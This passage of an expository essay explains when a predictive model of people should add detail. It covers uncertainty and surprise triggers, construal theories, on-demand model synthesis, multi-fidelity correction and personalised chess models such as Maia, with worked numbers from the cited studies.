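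Stopping early can save a lot of computation. In another test, Mark has opened the stove and four kitchen cabinets in search of salmon and is about to open the microwave. The record has 23 moments, but the last one alone gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave. The utility is −0.074, so the program stops there and doesn't use the other 22 moments.

AutoToM doesn't avoid the circularity, because it runs an enlarged model for every variable it considers adding and so has already computed the finer answers when it compares them. The term *α*|*M*| penalizes keeping a larger model but doesn't count the computation spent on trials. AutoToM saves computation mainly on questions where the first model passes and by leaving some moments unexamined. It also saves some by reusing hypotheses and probabilities from one trial model in the next.

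Zhang and colleagues compared the program with versions that lacked some of this flexibility, averaging the results over five sets of test questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9% | 11,300 |
| Always a POMDP | 72.0% | 15,000 |
| Never adds variables | 76.9% | 11,000 |
| Uses all past moments | 78.0% | 21,600 |
| Uses only the latest moment | 68.7% | 7,200 |

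Tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are a rough measure of computation. Adding variables only when needed raised the score by 4 points and used 3% more tokens. Considering earlier moments only when needed scored 12 points higher than using only the latest moment, and used about half as many tokens as considering every moment. GPT-4o on its own scored 63.4%. AutoToM scored 82.7% when people chose the agent model for each set of questions, only slightly better than when the choice was automatic.

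The POMDP version comes closest to using a detailed model for everything, and its average hides large differences between tests. It scored 50.8% against AutoToM's 81.4% on questions about how two people see each other's goals, which a standard POMDP doesn't represent. On a test where one person searches a home for objects, the POMDP fits the situation well, and it beat AutoToM by 79.8% to 75.5% while using only slightly more tokens. AutoToM also answered four fewer of that test's 600 questions correctly than the version that never adds variables. Choosing the level of detail for each question is most useful when the questions vary in kind, because a designer can find one suitable model for questions that are all alike.

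These figures come from the first version of the paper, from February 2025. They are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. The comparison between variants is more informative, since all of them use GPT-4o, but a stronger language model might depend less on the added variables. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of the variants in the table replaces the uncertainty trigger with a different one, so the comparison is better evidence for adjusting the level of detail than for using uncertainty to decide when to adjust it.

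### Confident answers that are wrong

An uncertainty trigger never fires when the coarse model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose the observer in the street sets *β* = 2 and assumes that the woman knows what he knows. The grocery is closed, so he gives crossing a probability of 0.018, and the entropy of this answer is 0.09 nats. With one hidden variable, her goal, AutoToM's formula gives a utility of −0.11, which is far above the threshold, so the predictor stops without adding detail. If she hasn't heard about the closure, she will almost certainly cross, and the observer's log loss will be 4.0 nats.

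Lowering the tolerance for uncertainty wouldn't solve this, even if the threshold were strict enough to make the program try adding her beliefs. With an 80% chance that she hasn't heard, the probability of crossing would become 0.80, the entropy would rise to 0.50 and the utility would fall to −0.54. AutoToM's rule would then reject the belief variable because it makes the answer less certain. If the 80% is right, the model with her beliefs has an average loss of 0.50 nats, and the model without them has an average loss of 3.23. Adding her beliefs therefore reduces the average loss by 2.7 nats, thirty times the entropy of the coarse answer.

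This happens because −*H* scores a model by its own estimate of its loss, and a model that leaves out a source of error underestimates its loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the adjustment step can miss the relevance of a mental variable and leave the model insufficient. They report in the NeurIPS version that the program's confidence resembles people's. This is useful in a program that works with people, though people can also be confidently wrong about each other.

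### Refining when behaviour is surprising

Once the woman steps off the kerb, the observer has evidence that his model is wrong. A trigger for adding detail can use such evidence by summing the coarse model's errors in predicting an agent's actions so far. Pöppel and Kopp (2019) tested this in *Satisficing Mentalizing* on people who moved a figure through mazes on a screen.

The study collected 687 complete paths through six mazes from 122 people recruited online. Each participant was tested in three conditions. In the known maze, people saw all the walls and a single exit. In the hidden-exit condition, they saw all the walls and four exits and had to find the exit of a given colour, but an exit showed its colour only when their figure had a clear line of sight to it. In the hidden-wall condition, they saw the exit but only the part of the maze within three cells of their figure. More than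 83% of paths in the known maze were within 20% of the shortest possible length, compared with fewer than 8% in the hidden-exit condition and about 32% in the hidden-wall condition.

Pöppel and Kopp built three specialised models, all of which use noisy rational choice to predict the next step. The simplest assumes the person knows the walls and the location of every exit, so it only has to infer which of four exits she wants. Another allows for the 24 arrangements of exit colours she might believe in. The last assumes she treats every cell she hasn't seen as open. A full model covers all 192 combinations of 4 goals, 24 exit arrangements and 2 beliefs about walls. Even the full model simplifies a great deal, because a maze of this size has about 10⁷⁸ possible wall layouts.

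The switching system starts with the simplest model. After each step *a*, it adds −ln *P*(*a*) to a running total, where *P*(*a*) is the probability the current model gave to that step. When the total exceeds a threshold of 20 nats, the system replays the whole path with all three specialised models and adopts the one that explains it best, which may be the one it already had. It then raises the threshold by half, to 30 and later to 45, to avoid reconsidering constantly. A step with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 nats, so it would take about 190 such steps to reach the first threshold, compared with seven steps with a probability of 0.05.

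The table gives the average log loss per path in nats, and the average computing time per path.

| Model | Known maze | Hidden exit | Hidden walls | All paths | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 1.2 |
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 2.6 |

The switching system had the lowest average loss overall and ran about 13 times faster than the full model. Losses varied widely between paths, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, but switching still did at least as well as the full model on 85% of the paths. In the hidden-exit condition, the two had nearly the same average loss, and the advantage of switching was mostly speed.

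In the hidden-exit condition, the simplest model was confident and wrong, with a loss of 75.4 nats. It predicts that people will head straight for their exit, but they wander from one exit to the next. A rule that added detail when the model was uncertain would not have helped, because the more detailed models are less certain. In one hidden-wall path that Pöppel and Kopp followed step by step, the full model could not usefully infer which exit the person wanted until she had seen the last exit and walked towards it, around step 68. The switching system had moved to the right model at step 21.

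The full model does surprisingly badly in the known maze, given that it contains the simplest model as a special case. Pöppel and Kopp say this is because it can't rule out enough combinations to make strong predictions, but that is probably only part of the reason. If a model weighted all 192 combinations jointly by Bayes' rule, starting from equal weights, the simplest model's assumptions would start with a share of 1/48, so the joint model could never lose more than ln 48, or 3.9 nats, relative to the simplest model on any path. The full model lost 15 nats more than the simplest model on average. It keeps separate weights for goals and beliefs, and it revises the weights on exit arrangements only when the view of the exits changes, so a person's walking straight to an exit doesn't count as evidence that she knew where it was. Switching beat this particular full model, but exact averaging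 over the same combinations might have predicted much better, though it would still have been slow.

The surprise trigger works only after the coarse model has made bad predictions, so it suits an agent whom the system watches for some time. It doesn't help with a single query about a stranger, or about what someone will do next year, because the system has no recent errors to add up. When the trigger fires, the system has to replay the past with every candidate model. This takes little compute with three models, but Pöppel and Kopp say it won't scale to a large set. They suggest replaying only the surprising moments, or trying the models in a fixed order.

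It also gives false alarms. If two routes are equally good, each step gets a probability of at most one half and adds at least 0.69 nats, even if the person behaves exactly as the model assumes. Twenty-nine such steps exceed the threshold. Pöppel and Kopp therefore tried a second measure:

$$S_2(a) = \ln\left(1 + P_{\max} - P(a)\right)$$

*P*_max is the probability of the action the model considers most likely, so the surprise is zero whenever the person takes that action or one equally likely. Calculating *P*_max at every step takes extra computation, and the switching system's run time rose from 2.2 to 4.4 times that of the fastest model. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

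The second measure can miss a useless model that the original measure would catch. If a model gives all four directions the same probability at every step, its *S*₂ is always zero, so it would never trigger refinement. Under the original measure, it would reach 20 nats in 15 steps. Log loss includes both the uncertainty expressed in a model's predictions and the error beyond that uncertainty, so a system that adds up the plain loss can detect both, though with some false alarms.

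### Stopping when another level adds little

Gurney and Marsella's Theory of Mind Utility, which derives a person's beliefs from what she has come across, deals with the slightly different choice of when an observer should stop reasoning about someone. It has one stopping rule for the number of explanations the observer considers and another for the depth of his reasoning about what people think of each other.

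For the number of explanations, the observer proposes candidate beliefs one at a time and gives each a fit score *f* between 0 and 1, according to how well it accounts for the person's behaviour given what she has been exposed to. His confidence after *ℓ* candidates is

$$C_\ell = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} (1 - f_j)$$

in the version that Gurney and Marsella implemented. He stops as soon as this exceeds a high threshold, and he also stops when he reaches a limit set by his own capacity. In the second case, he keeps the best candidate if his confidence is above a lower threshold and otherwise rejects the attempt. A rejected attempt makes him rely less on the same assumptions next time. An observer who insists that Sam thinks the popcorn bag contains pickles, for instance, finds that none of his explanations fit her behaviour. He then becomes readier to consider popcorn.

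The predictor stops adding levels of reasoning about what another person thinks when the expected gain from one more level is below a fixed threshold. With Sam's bag, he stops at the first level because what she thinks is in the bag doesn't depend on what she thinks about him. He also never uses more levels than he can handle, or more than he attributes to the other person.

Gurney and Marsella point out that high confidence in this theory shows that the behaviour makes sense, not that the best candidate is the only good explanation. Suppose that the woman's need for milk and her liking for the grocer each explain her crossing with a fit of 0.9. Confidence is then 0.99, and the observer stops. But the two explanations predict different actions after she reads the notice on the door, so a query about what she does then needs more detail. An uncertainty trigger would detect this case, because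 two equally good explanations with different predictions leave the probability of each answer at about one half. Poor explanations can also add up, so that three candidates with a fit of 0.4 each give a confidence of 0.78.

The circularity returns because the observer has to estimate how much more confident another level of reasoning would make him before he has done that reasoning. The theory leaves such details to whoever implements it. A separate process decides when to start reasoning about another mind, based on factors such as unequal information and the complexity of the social setting. The implementation shows that the definitions are consistent with one another. Gurney and Marsella derive predictions from the theory, but their tests so far are worked examples in software, not experiments with people.

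A rule that looks only one step ahead can also stop too early when two additions help only in combination. In the chess position where the fork needs a quiet preparatory move, searching one move deeper finds that move but no gain from it, because the knight attacks the king and queen only one step later. AutoToM has the same weakness, because it adds variables one at a time and stops when no single addition raises the score.

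### Finding confident errors before they cost anything

To catch a confident error before its predictions fail, a system has to do computation that the coarse answer seems to make unnecessary. One option that takes fairly little computation is to rerun the coarse model with one of its assumptions reversed. In the street example with *β* = 2, the probability of crossing is 0.018 if the woman has heard about the closure and almost 1 if she hasn't. This large difference shows that the answer depends on whether she has heard, which the coarse model took for granted. The check needs one extra coarse run per assumption, so ten assumptions need ten extra runs, or 1,023 if the system also tests them in combination. In Pöppel and Kopp's mazes, running all three specialised models on a path takes about 4.1 milliseconds in total, an eighth of the full model's time. The check can find only errors that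 come from assumptions on its list.

Other signals come from the query itself. A system can add detail whenever the stakes are high, however confident the coarse answer is. Experiments suggest that people likewise reason more deeply about each other when more money is at stake. A system can also learn which kinds of situation tend to need more computation. For example, a chess program can search more on positions where it predicts that a human player would think for longer. In Just-in-Time modelling, the system finds out what is missing while it runs a simulation. All of these methods can catch confident errors, but only in the kinds of query where the designer or the training data has already revealed such errors.

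The most general check is a random audit, in which the system runs the finer model on a small fraction of all queries, regardless of the coarse answer. If the finer model takes 100 times as much computation as the coarse one, auditing 1% of queries doubles the total computation. If one query in a thousand has a confident wrong answer, the audits catch about one such error per 100,000 queries. Audits therefore miss too many errors to correct individual answers reliably, but each one measures the divergence between *p* and *q* for one query. After enough audits, the system can estimate what refinement is worth for each kind of query without running the finer model every time. The system can also audit important queries more often.

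An audit measures how far the two models disagree, and the finer model can be the one that is wrong. If the true probabilities are *r*, the real gain from refinement is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$$

which is negative when *q* is further from the truth than *p*. In Pöppel and Kopp's known maze, the full model's predictions differed a lot from those of the simplest model, and a trigger that relied on disagreement would have refined. The average loss would then have more than doubled, from 13.8 nats to 29.1. Only the record of how people moved shows that the simplest model was the better one.

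## Building the finer model and combining it with the coarse one

Once the trigger fires, the predictor has to choose which details to add and then reconcile the finer model's answer with the coarse model's. It can choose the details before running the finer model or add them during the run. Psychologists have studied both methods as theories of how people mentally simplify problems, and a world model could use either to build its models of agents.

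### Choosing the details before planning

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a construal, a simplified version of the task that contains a subset of its cause-and-effect relationships. Someone rearranging a living room might think about what happens when she pulls the coffee table and ignore what happens if she backs into the couch. Each relationship gives a probability to every state that could follow an action. For each state, the construal multiplies the probabilities from the relationships it includes, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

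The planner finds the best plan *π_c* for this simplified world and carries it out in the real one, where she may trip over the couch. The value of the construal is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where *U*(*π_c*) is how well the plan works in the real task and |*c*| is the number of relationships in the construal. A detail therefore belongs in the construal only if it improves the plan by more than the fixed charge for including it. Ho and colleagues call the construal that maximises this value a value-guided construal.

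Ho and colleagues tested value-guided construal with mazes that each contained seven obstacles. After finishing a maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their mental model. In a later set of mazes, some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. After finishing one of these mazes, people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to choose the real one. The researchers fitted these answers with a statistical model that contained value-guided construal and ten other predictors, including visual cues. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

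The theory specifies which construal is best but not how to find it. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals, and scoring one exactly requires planning in the simplified maze and then testing the plan in the full one. The planner therefore has to consider every obstacle to decide which ones to include, which is the same circularity that affects exact rules for when to refine.

### Adding details during the simulation

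Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, avoid the search over construals by building one during a single simulation. Their Just-in-Time model keeps a list of objects, which at the start holds only what every problem needs. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate: move the simulation forward one step, using only the objects on the list.
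2. Look ahead: check the actual scene near the simulated position for anything that would affect what happens next.
3. Encode: add whatever the check finds to the list, and drop at random some objects that have not mattered for a while.

In the maze, the simulator plans a route around the obstacles on its list, and the lookahead checks whether the next square is free. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it to the list and plans again. In the second task, a ball falls through an array of fixed blocks and people predict where it will land. The simulator is a physics engine with random errors in the starting position and the bounces, and the lookahead checks a small circle around the ball. The model's prediction of how well people will remember an object is the fraction of many runs that end with that object on the list.

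Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine measures from Ho and colleagues' maze experiments and ran new experiments with the falling ball. The table gives the correlation between each theory's predictions and what people did.

| Task and measure | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Maze: hidden obstacles people chose to reveal, first experiment | 0.88 | 0.65 |
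| Maze: hidden obstacles people chose to reveal, second experiment | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Ball: memory for blocks | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ball: memory for blocks, scenes that separate the theories | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The two theories make nearly the same predictions about memory in the mazes, so the first row barely distinguishes them. The gap is wider in the next two rows, where obstacles stayed invisible until people moved the mouse over them. That set-up may favour the Just-in-Time model, because people could learn about an obstacle only by looking for it.

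The last row is the strongest evidence. Chen and colleagues built scenes with two kinds of block. The ball was certain to hit the first kind, but it would have landed in the same place without that block. It hit the second kind only about half the time, but each hit changed where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts that people remember the blocks that change the result, and the Just-in-Time model predicts that they remember the blocks the ball hits most often. The memories of the 50 participants matched the Just-in-Time model's prediction, using settings fitted to the earlier ball experiment.

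To compare efficiency, Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored each method by

$$V = \mathbb{E}[U] - \alpha\, C_{\text{computation}} - \beta\, C_{\text{representation}}$$

*U* is minus the length of the path a model found, *C*_computation is the number of positions its search examined, and *C*_representation is the number of obstacles it represented. The Just-in-Time model was compared with value-guided construal, a random choice of obstacles, and a planner that always included every obstacle, over a wide range of the weights *α* and *β* given to computation and representation. It scored best at most weights, and it represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal did. Value-guided construal scored best when the weight on computation was zero and the weight on representation was close to zero. Including every obstacle scored best when the weight on computation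 was high and the weight on representation was low, presumably because the Just-in-Time model has to plan again each time it runs into an obstacle that it left out.

That last exception may matter less for models of agents. An extra obstacle in the mazes adds little work to each step of the search, but each extra yes-or-no mental variable in an agent model can double the number of cases. A system that includes everything therefore also needs more computation.

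### What would have to hold for minds

These experiments concern obstacles and falling balls. In both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, objects affect each other only when they are close together, and the whole scene stays in view, so one glance is enough to check whether something missing from the model matters for the next step. Using the same loop on people would require a similarly quick check at each step of the simulation.

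Some facts about people meet this condition. A simulation of the woman walking home could start with only her position and her need for milk. When she reaches the grocery, the lookahead detects that the shop is closed and has a notice on the door, so the system adds a variable for whether she has heard about the closure. But she might also have quarrelled with the grocer last month and avoided him ever since. A lookahead confined to the street would miss this because nothing there shows it.

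Missing beliefs are also harder to notice than missing obstacles. When the Just-in-Time model leaves out a wall, the simulated path runs into it, and comparing the path with the scene reveals the error. If the predictor wrongly assumes that the woman has heard about the closure, the simulated woman walks past the shop and nothing in the scene contradicts this. To catch the error, the predictor would need a lookahead that searches what it knows about her instead of the space around her, for example by working out at each decision what she would have to know to make that choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar local search might work in logical reasoning and in retrieving concepts from memory, but they tested only the two visual tasks.

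### Writing a new model for each question

Another approach does not require relevance to be local. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose anything that might be relevant to a question, however remote, and to write a small model containing only those things. They call such a system a Model Synthesis Architecture. The small model is a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a probability for each possible result.

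Their version starts from a short text, such as a report on a tug-of-war tournament, and a set of questions about it. It works in five steps:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into lines of code, which may refer to functions that do not exist yet.
2. It writes out background knowledge in plain English, for instance that athletes differ in strength, and that how hard they pull depends on strength and effort.
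3. It lists the variables in that description and which of them depend on which.
4. It writes a program that defines all these variables, including any functions that the first step left undefined.
5. A standard inference algorithm runs the program and answers the questions.

At the first three steps, the system generates several candidates and keeps the one that the language model scores highest. At the fourth, it keeps the first program that runs. Inference uses rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly with random strengths and efforts and discards every run whose match results differ from the reported ones. The probability that Alice wins is the share of the remaining runs in which she wins.

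AutoToM also uses a language model to build a model for each question, but it assembles the model from a fixed set of variable types, such as goals and beliefs. The Model Synthesis Architecture can add any kind of variable. When a commentator in Wong and colleagues' experiments mentioned that an athlete had just taken an energy drink, the language model wrote a line of code that multiplied her pulling strength by 1.3. After a report that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle, it multiplied that athlete's strength by 0.7 in later matches.

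The test used stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read about a few matches and answered eight questions, such as how strong an athlete was, how much effort she had made in one match, and who would win the next. In the first experiment, the text explained how strength and effort produce results, and the second left most of this out. In the third, 20 people added comments that would have changed their own predictions, and another 20 judged the resulting stories. Wong and colleagues compared the answers with those of their system and of the same language model working alone, with and without written-out reasoning.

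The system's answers correlated well with people's in all three experiments, and the spread of its answers was about as close to people's as one random half of the participants was to the other. It matched people better than the language model alone did, except on the biathlon, where the two did about equally well. Its advantage was clearest in the third experiment, where the comments brought in new variables. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model alone often overreacted to surprises, so that one loss by a fast runner could outweigh all her wins. An explicit program with a fixed strength for each athlete weighs that loss against her other results.

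This is closer to modelling minds than the maze and ball tasks are, since effort is partly a mental variable. However, the experiments measured agreement with people's judgements, which were noisy and may be wrong about who wins. The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better both alone and inside their system, so the gap between the model alone and the full system may have changed.

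The programs also depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. The system couldn't handle a remark like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers supplied an example in which events happened in order. A system that builds a finer model of an agent this way can add only the kinds of detail that its language model can write into a program.

### Correcting the coarse answer with a few fine runs

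So far the finer model has replaced the coarse one. It is often better to keep both and use a few fine runs to correct many coarse ones. Engineers call this multi-fidelity modelling.

The standard formula comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, who wanted to combine a few runs of an expensive simulation with many runs of a simpler one. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In the notation of *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023), for two levels, it is

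$$f_{\text{fine}}(x) = b\, f_{\text{coarse}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *b* is a scaling factor, and *δ*(*x*) is the discrepancy left after scaling. The method treats *δ* as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every input. The uncertainty is small near inputs where both models have run and larger elsewhere. The formula assumes that once the coarse output at *x* is known, coarse outputs at other inputs give no further information about the fine output at *x*. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes how the formula extends to any number of levels, each correcting the one below.

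For a query about an average, a simpler correction is enough. Suppose the query is what share of the grocery's regular customers will try to shop there tomorrow. Each run picks a customer at random and predicts whether she will go. The coarse model uses only her habits and what she needs, and the fine model also infers what she has heard. The predictor runs the coarse model on 1,000 customers and predicts that 62% of them will go. It also runs the fine model on 20 of those customers and predicts that 50% of them will go, compared with 60% of the same 20 under the coarse model.

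Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, give the corrected estimate as

$$\hat{s} = \bar{f}_{\text{fine},20} + \alpha\left(\bar{f}_{\text{coarse},1000} - \bar{f}_{\text{coarse},20}\right)$$

With *α* = 1, this is 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.52. In the coarse model, the 20 customers are 0.02 less likely to go than customers in general, so the correction raises the fine average by 0.02. On average over many samples, the corrected estimate equals the fine model's answer however bad the coarse model is, so it also includes any mistakes in the fine model.

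The benefit of the coarse runs depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two models' outputs. Suppose the models disagree about only two of the 20 customers, and the coarse model sends both to the shop. The correlation is then 0.82. The standard error is 0.11 with the 20 fine runs alone and 0.07 with the correction. Matching that with fine runs alone would take about 54 of them. The value of *α* that minimises the error is *ρ* times the ratio of the fine model's standard deviation to the coarse model's. Here it is 0.83, and using it barely changes the estimate.

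The coarse runs also take computation. With one coarse model and the best split between the two, the correction beats spending everything on fine runs if

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{coarse}}}{c_{\text{fine}}}} < 1$$

where *c* is the computation that one run takes. The square of the left-hand side is the corrected estimate's error variance, as a fraction of the variance from fine runs alone with the same total computation.

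| Computation of a coarse run, relative to a fine run | Correlation needed to break even | Error variance at correlation 0.8 | Error variance at correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 1/10 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 1/100 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

If a coarse run takes a hundredth of the computation of a fine run, even a weakly correlated coarse model helps a little. If it takes half, the coarse model helps only when the two models agree almost perfectly on who is more likely to go.

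A coarse model can be badly wrong and still correlate highly with the fine model. If it gave every customer a probability exactly 0.1 too high, the correlation would be 1 and the paired runs would remove the whole error. But a coarse model that assumes everyone knows the grocery has closed gives almost every customer the same tiny probability, whatever she has heard. Its output is almost no help in predicting how the fine model's predictions vary from one customer to another, even if it is run a million times. Multi-fidelity correction therefore works well for errors that are much the same for everybody, but poorly for errors that depend on a mental state the coarse model leaves out.

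The same method can apply to one person if the models include randomness. The coarse and finer runs in each pair must use the same random draw of the uncertain facts about her, such as whether she has milk at home and how much of a hurry she is in. Otherwise the two outputs vary independently and their correlation is zero.

### When the two levels contradict each other

A system that refines some queries and not others can give answers that cannot all be true. Suppose someone asks whether a city's bus drivers will strike next month. The coarse model knows that strikes are rare and gives a probability of 0.2. Later, two narrower queries trigger refinement. The finer model represents the drivers and their negotiators, and it gives a probability of 0.6 that the members vote for a strike and 0.5 that a strike follows if they do. Together these imply

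$$P(\text{strike}) = 0.5 \times 0.6 + P(\text{strike} \mid \text{no vote}) \times 0.4 \ge 0.3$$

so the coarse answer of 0.2 contradicts them.

If the fine answers are right, the coarse answer loses at least 0.03 nats on average, and more if drivers sometimes strike without a vote. The contradiction is a problem even when nobody knows which answer is right. Someone who could bet with the system at its own odds could combine bets on the strike and the vote to guarantee a gain of at least 0.10 for every 1.00 that the strike bet pays. A user who plans around the first answer on Monday and the other two on Tuesday has an inconsistent plan, and the system's answer about the strike depends on how she phrases the question.

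Answers from a single probabilistic program are consistent with each other because they all come from one joint distribution. Wong and colleagues, for example, use the same program to answer all eight questions about a story. But a new question the next day would lead to a new program, possibly with different variables, so its answer might not be consistent with the earlier ones. One model could cover every related question, though the system would have to know in advance which questions people will ask.

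A simple remedy is to store the results of earlier refinements and build on them. When someone asks about the strike again, the system looks up the probabilities of a vote and of a strike following it. It then needs only the probability of a strike if there is no vote, which it can take from the coarse model. If that probability is 0.05, the overall probability of a strike is 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, which agrees with all the stored results and requires no new run of the fine model.

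The store also causes difficulties. It can't change the 0.2 a user has already acted on. Its contents go out of date, so if the union's leader resigns, the system has to detect that both stored answers depended on her. As the store grows, finding the relevant entries takes longer, and checking that a long list of probabilities for interlocking statements is consistent is NP-hard in general. The Just-in-Time model instead drops objects from memory as it goes, which saves memory within one simulation but leaves less to reuse in the next. Chen and colleagues think people combine the two approaches in familiar places, where they already know which landmarks matter. They leave this to future work, and Wong and colleagues do the same with learning from earlier programs.

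The alternative is to change the coarse model itself. Peherstorfer and colleagues call this adaptation, in which fine runs update the coarse model during the computation. Their survey presents it as a way to save computation in engineering problems, but it would also reduce contradictions between levels. The usual updates add the difference between the fine and coarse outputs or multiply by their ratio. For the bus drivers, these corrections are +0.12 and ×1.6. For another union with a coarse probability of 0.4, they give 0.52 and 0.64. For a coarse probability of 0.7, multiplying gives 1.12, which is impossible. Correcting the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is safer for probabilities and gives about 0.56 and 0.81 in these two cases.

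Updating the coarse model improves answers to queries that the system never refines, which a store of past answers cannot do, but it can also spread mistakes. One refined strike forecast isn't enough to tell whether the coarse model underestimates strikes everywhere or only among bus drivers. Peherstorfer and colleagues report that simplified models tend to match detailed ones well in some regions of the input and hardly at all in others, so a correction learned in one region may do harm elsewhere. A coarse model that is right on average can still contradict a fine answer about one union. To remove every contradiction, the coarse answer to every query would have to equal the probability-weighted average of the finer answers.

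Under that same condition, the uncertainty in a coarse answer limits how much computation selective refinement can save. A contradiction is therefore a sign that the system can't rely on the coarse model's confidence for this kind of query. The system can find a contradiction among stored answers with only a little arithmetic and no new fine run, as it did for the strike, but only where earlier queries have already led it to refine something nearby.

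## When more detail predicts people better, and when it does not

Adding detail to a model of people is worthwhile only if the finer model predicts better than the coarse one. A finer model may not predict better, even if it describes how people think more accurately, because the predictor has to estimate the extra detail from limited data.

### What it costs to estimate detail

Suppose a predictor sets a model's *k* extra parameters to the values that best fit *n* independent observations of a person. By chance, the estimates miss the best values, and this adds about

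$$\frac{k}{2n}$$

nats to the average log loss on new observations. The cost doesn't depend on what the parameters mean. A parameter that is off by a small amount *e* adds about ½*Fe*² to the loss, where *F* measures how sharply the loss curves around the best value. The sharper the curve, the more precise the estimate, and the average of *e*² is about 1/(*nF*). *F* therefore cancels, and each parameter costs 1/(2*n*).

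Twenty extra parameters add 0.2 nats to the loss on new observations when a model is fitted to 50 observations, and 0.02 when it is fitted to 500. Even if the parameters are useless, they lower the loss on the observations used for fitting by about *k*/(2*n*). A predictor that uses those same observations to compare the models with and without the extra parameters will therefore overrate the larger one by about 0.4 nats at 50 observations.

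Suppose a finer model with *k* perfectly chosen parameters would reduce log loss by Δ nats per decision. If those parameters must be fitted, the model matches the coarser one after *n* = *k*/(2Δ) decisions and predicts better after that. For the chess player who finds the fork only half the time when she is short of time, the simulation reduces the loss by 0.22 nats. If it has 20 parameters that the predictor must fit to her own play, it starts to predict better than the coarser model after about 45 of her hurried decisions. With the same number of parameters, a reduction of only 0.02 nats would require 500 decisions.

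The formula assumes that *n* is large compared with *k* and that the predictor has no prior knowledge of the parameters. In practice, the predictor's knowledge of people in general can substitute for observations of one person. Some detail also requires no fitting. If the observer in the street sees the woman reading the notice on the grocery door, he learns what she believes without estimating a parameter.

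### Learning one chess player's habits

Chess is a good place to test this because the website Lichess stores huge numbers of games with the players' ratings and clock times. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a neural network trained to predict the move a person will play instead of the best move. Maia has nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point band of ratings. It predicts up to about 53% of moves, compared with at most 41% for Stockfish and 46% for Leela, two engines built to win.

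The chess model Maia describes a player only by her rating. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, added detail by training it further on one player's games. Accuracy on that player's moves rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, for blunders as well as good moves. The personal models could also identify the right player out of 400 in 98% of cases, given her moves from 100 games.

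*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method improved on Maia only with about 5,000 or more games per player, which is roughly 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. With 1,000 games, the personal model predicted worse than the general one.

Their own program, Maia4All, needs far fewer games. It builds on *Maia-2* (2024), a single network that takes the player's rating as an input and so replaces Maia's nine versions. Tang and colleagues first retrained this network on very active players at every level, with a separate list of numbers representing each player. For a new player, another network finds the active players whose style is most like hers and averages their lists. Maia4All then adjusts this averaged list to fit her games, without changing the rest of the network.

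The test used 110 new players and 2,048 later moves from each. Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average log loss, so the table gives the logarithm of their figures.

| Model | Log loss per move, 20 games (nats) | Log loss per move, 500 games (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| General model, rating only | 1.511 | 1.511 |
| Personal fit without the retraining on active players | 1.505 | 1.503 |
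| Maia4All, adjusting only the player's list | 1.458 | 1.442 |
| Maia4All, adjusting the whole network | 1.476 | 1.434 |

The last two rows show the effect of estimation error. Adjusting the whole network does worse than adjusting the short list with 20 games, but better with 500. The formula doesn't apply exactly, since the network starts from a good guess and has millions of parameters, but the pattern is the same. Personal detail improves predictions by about 0.05 nats per move after 20 games and 0.07 after 500, so a predictor can learn much of a player's style from 20 games if it has already learned from other people how styles vary.

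### Adding search to a model of a chess player

A chess model can also add detail by simulating how a player looks ahead. One simple way is to limit how far a strong engine searches until it is as weak as the player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, which searched from 1 to 15 moves deep. The deepest version best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players it would easily beat. Limiting the search makes an engine lose as often as a weak player without making the same mistakes.

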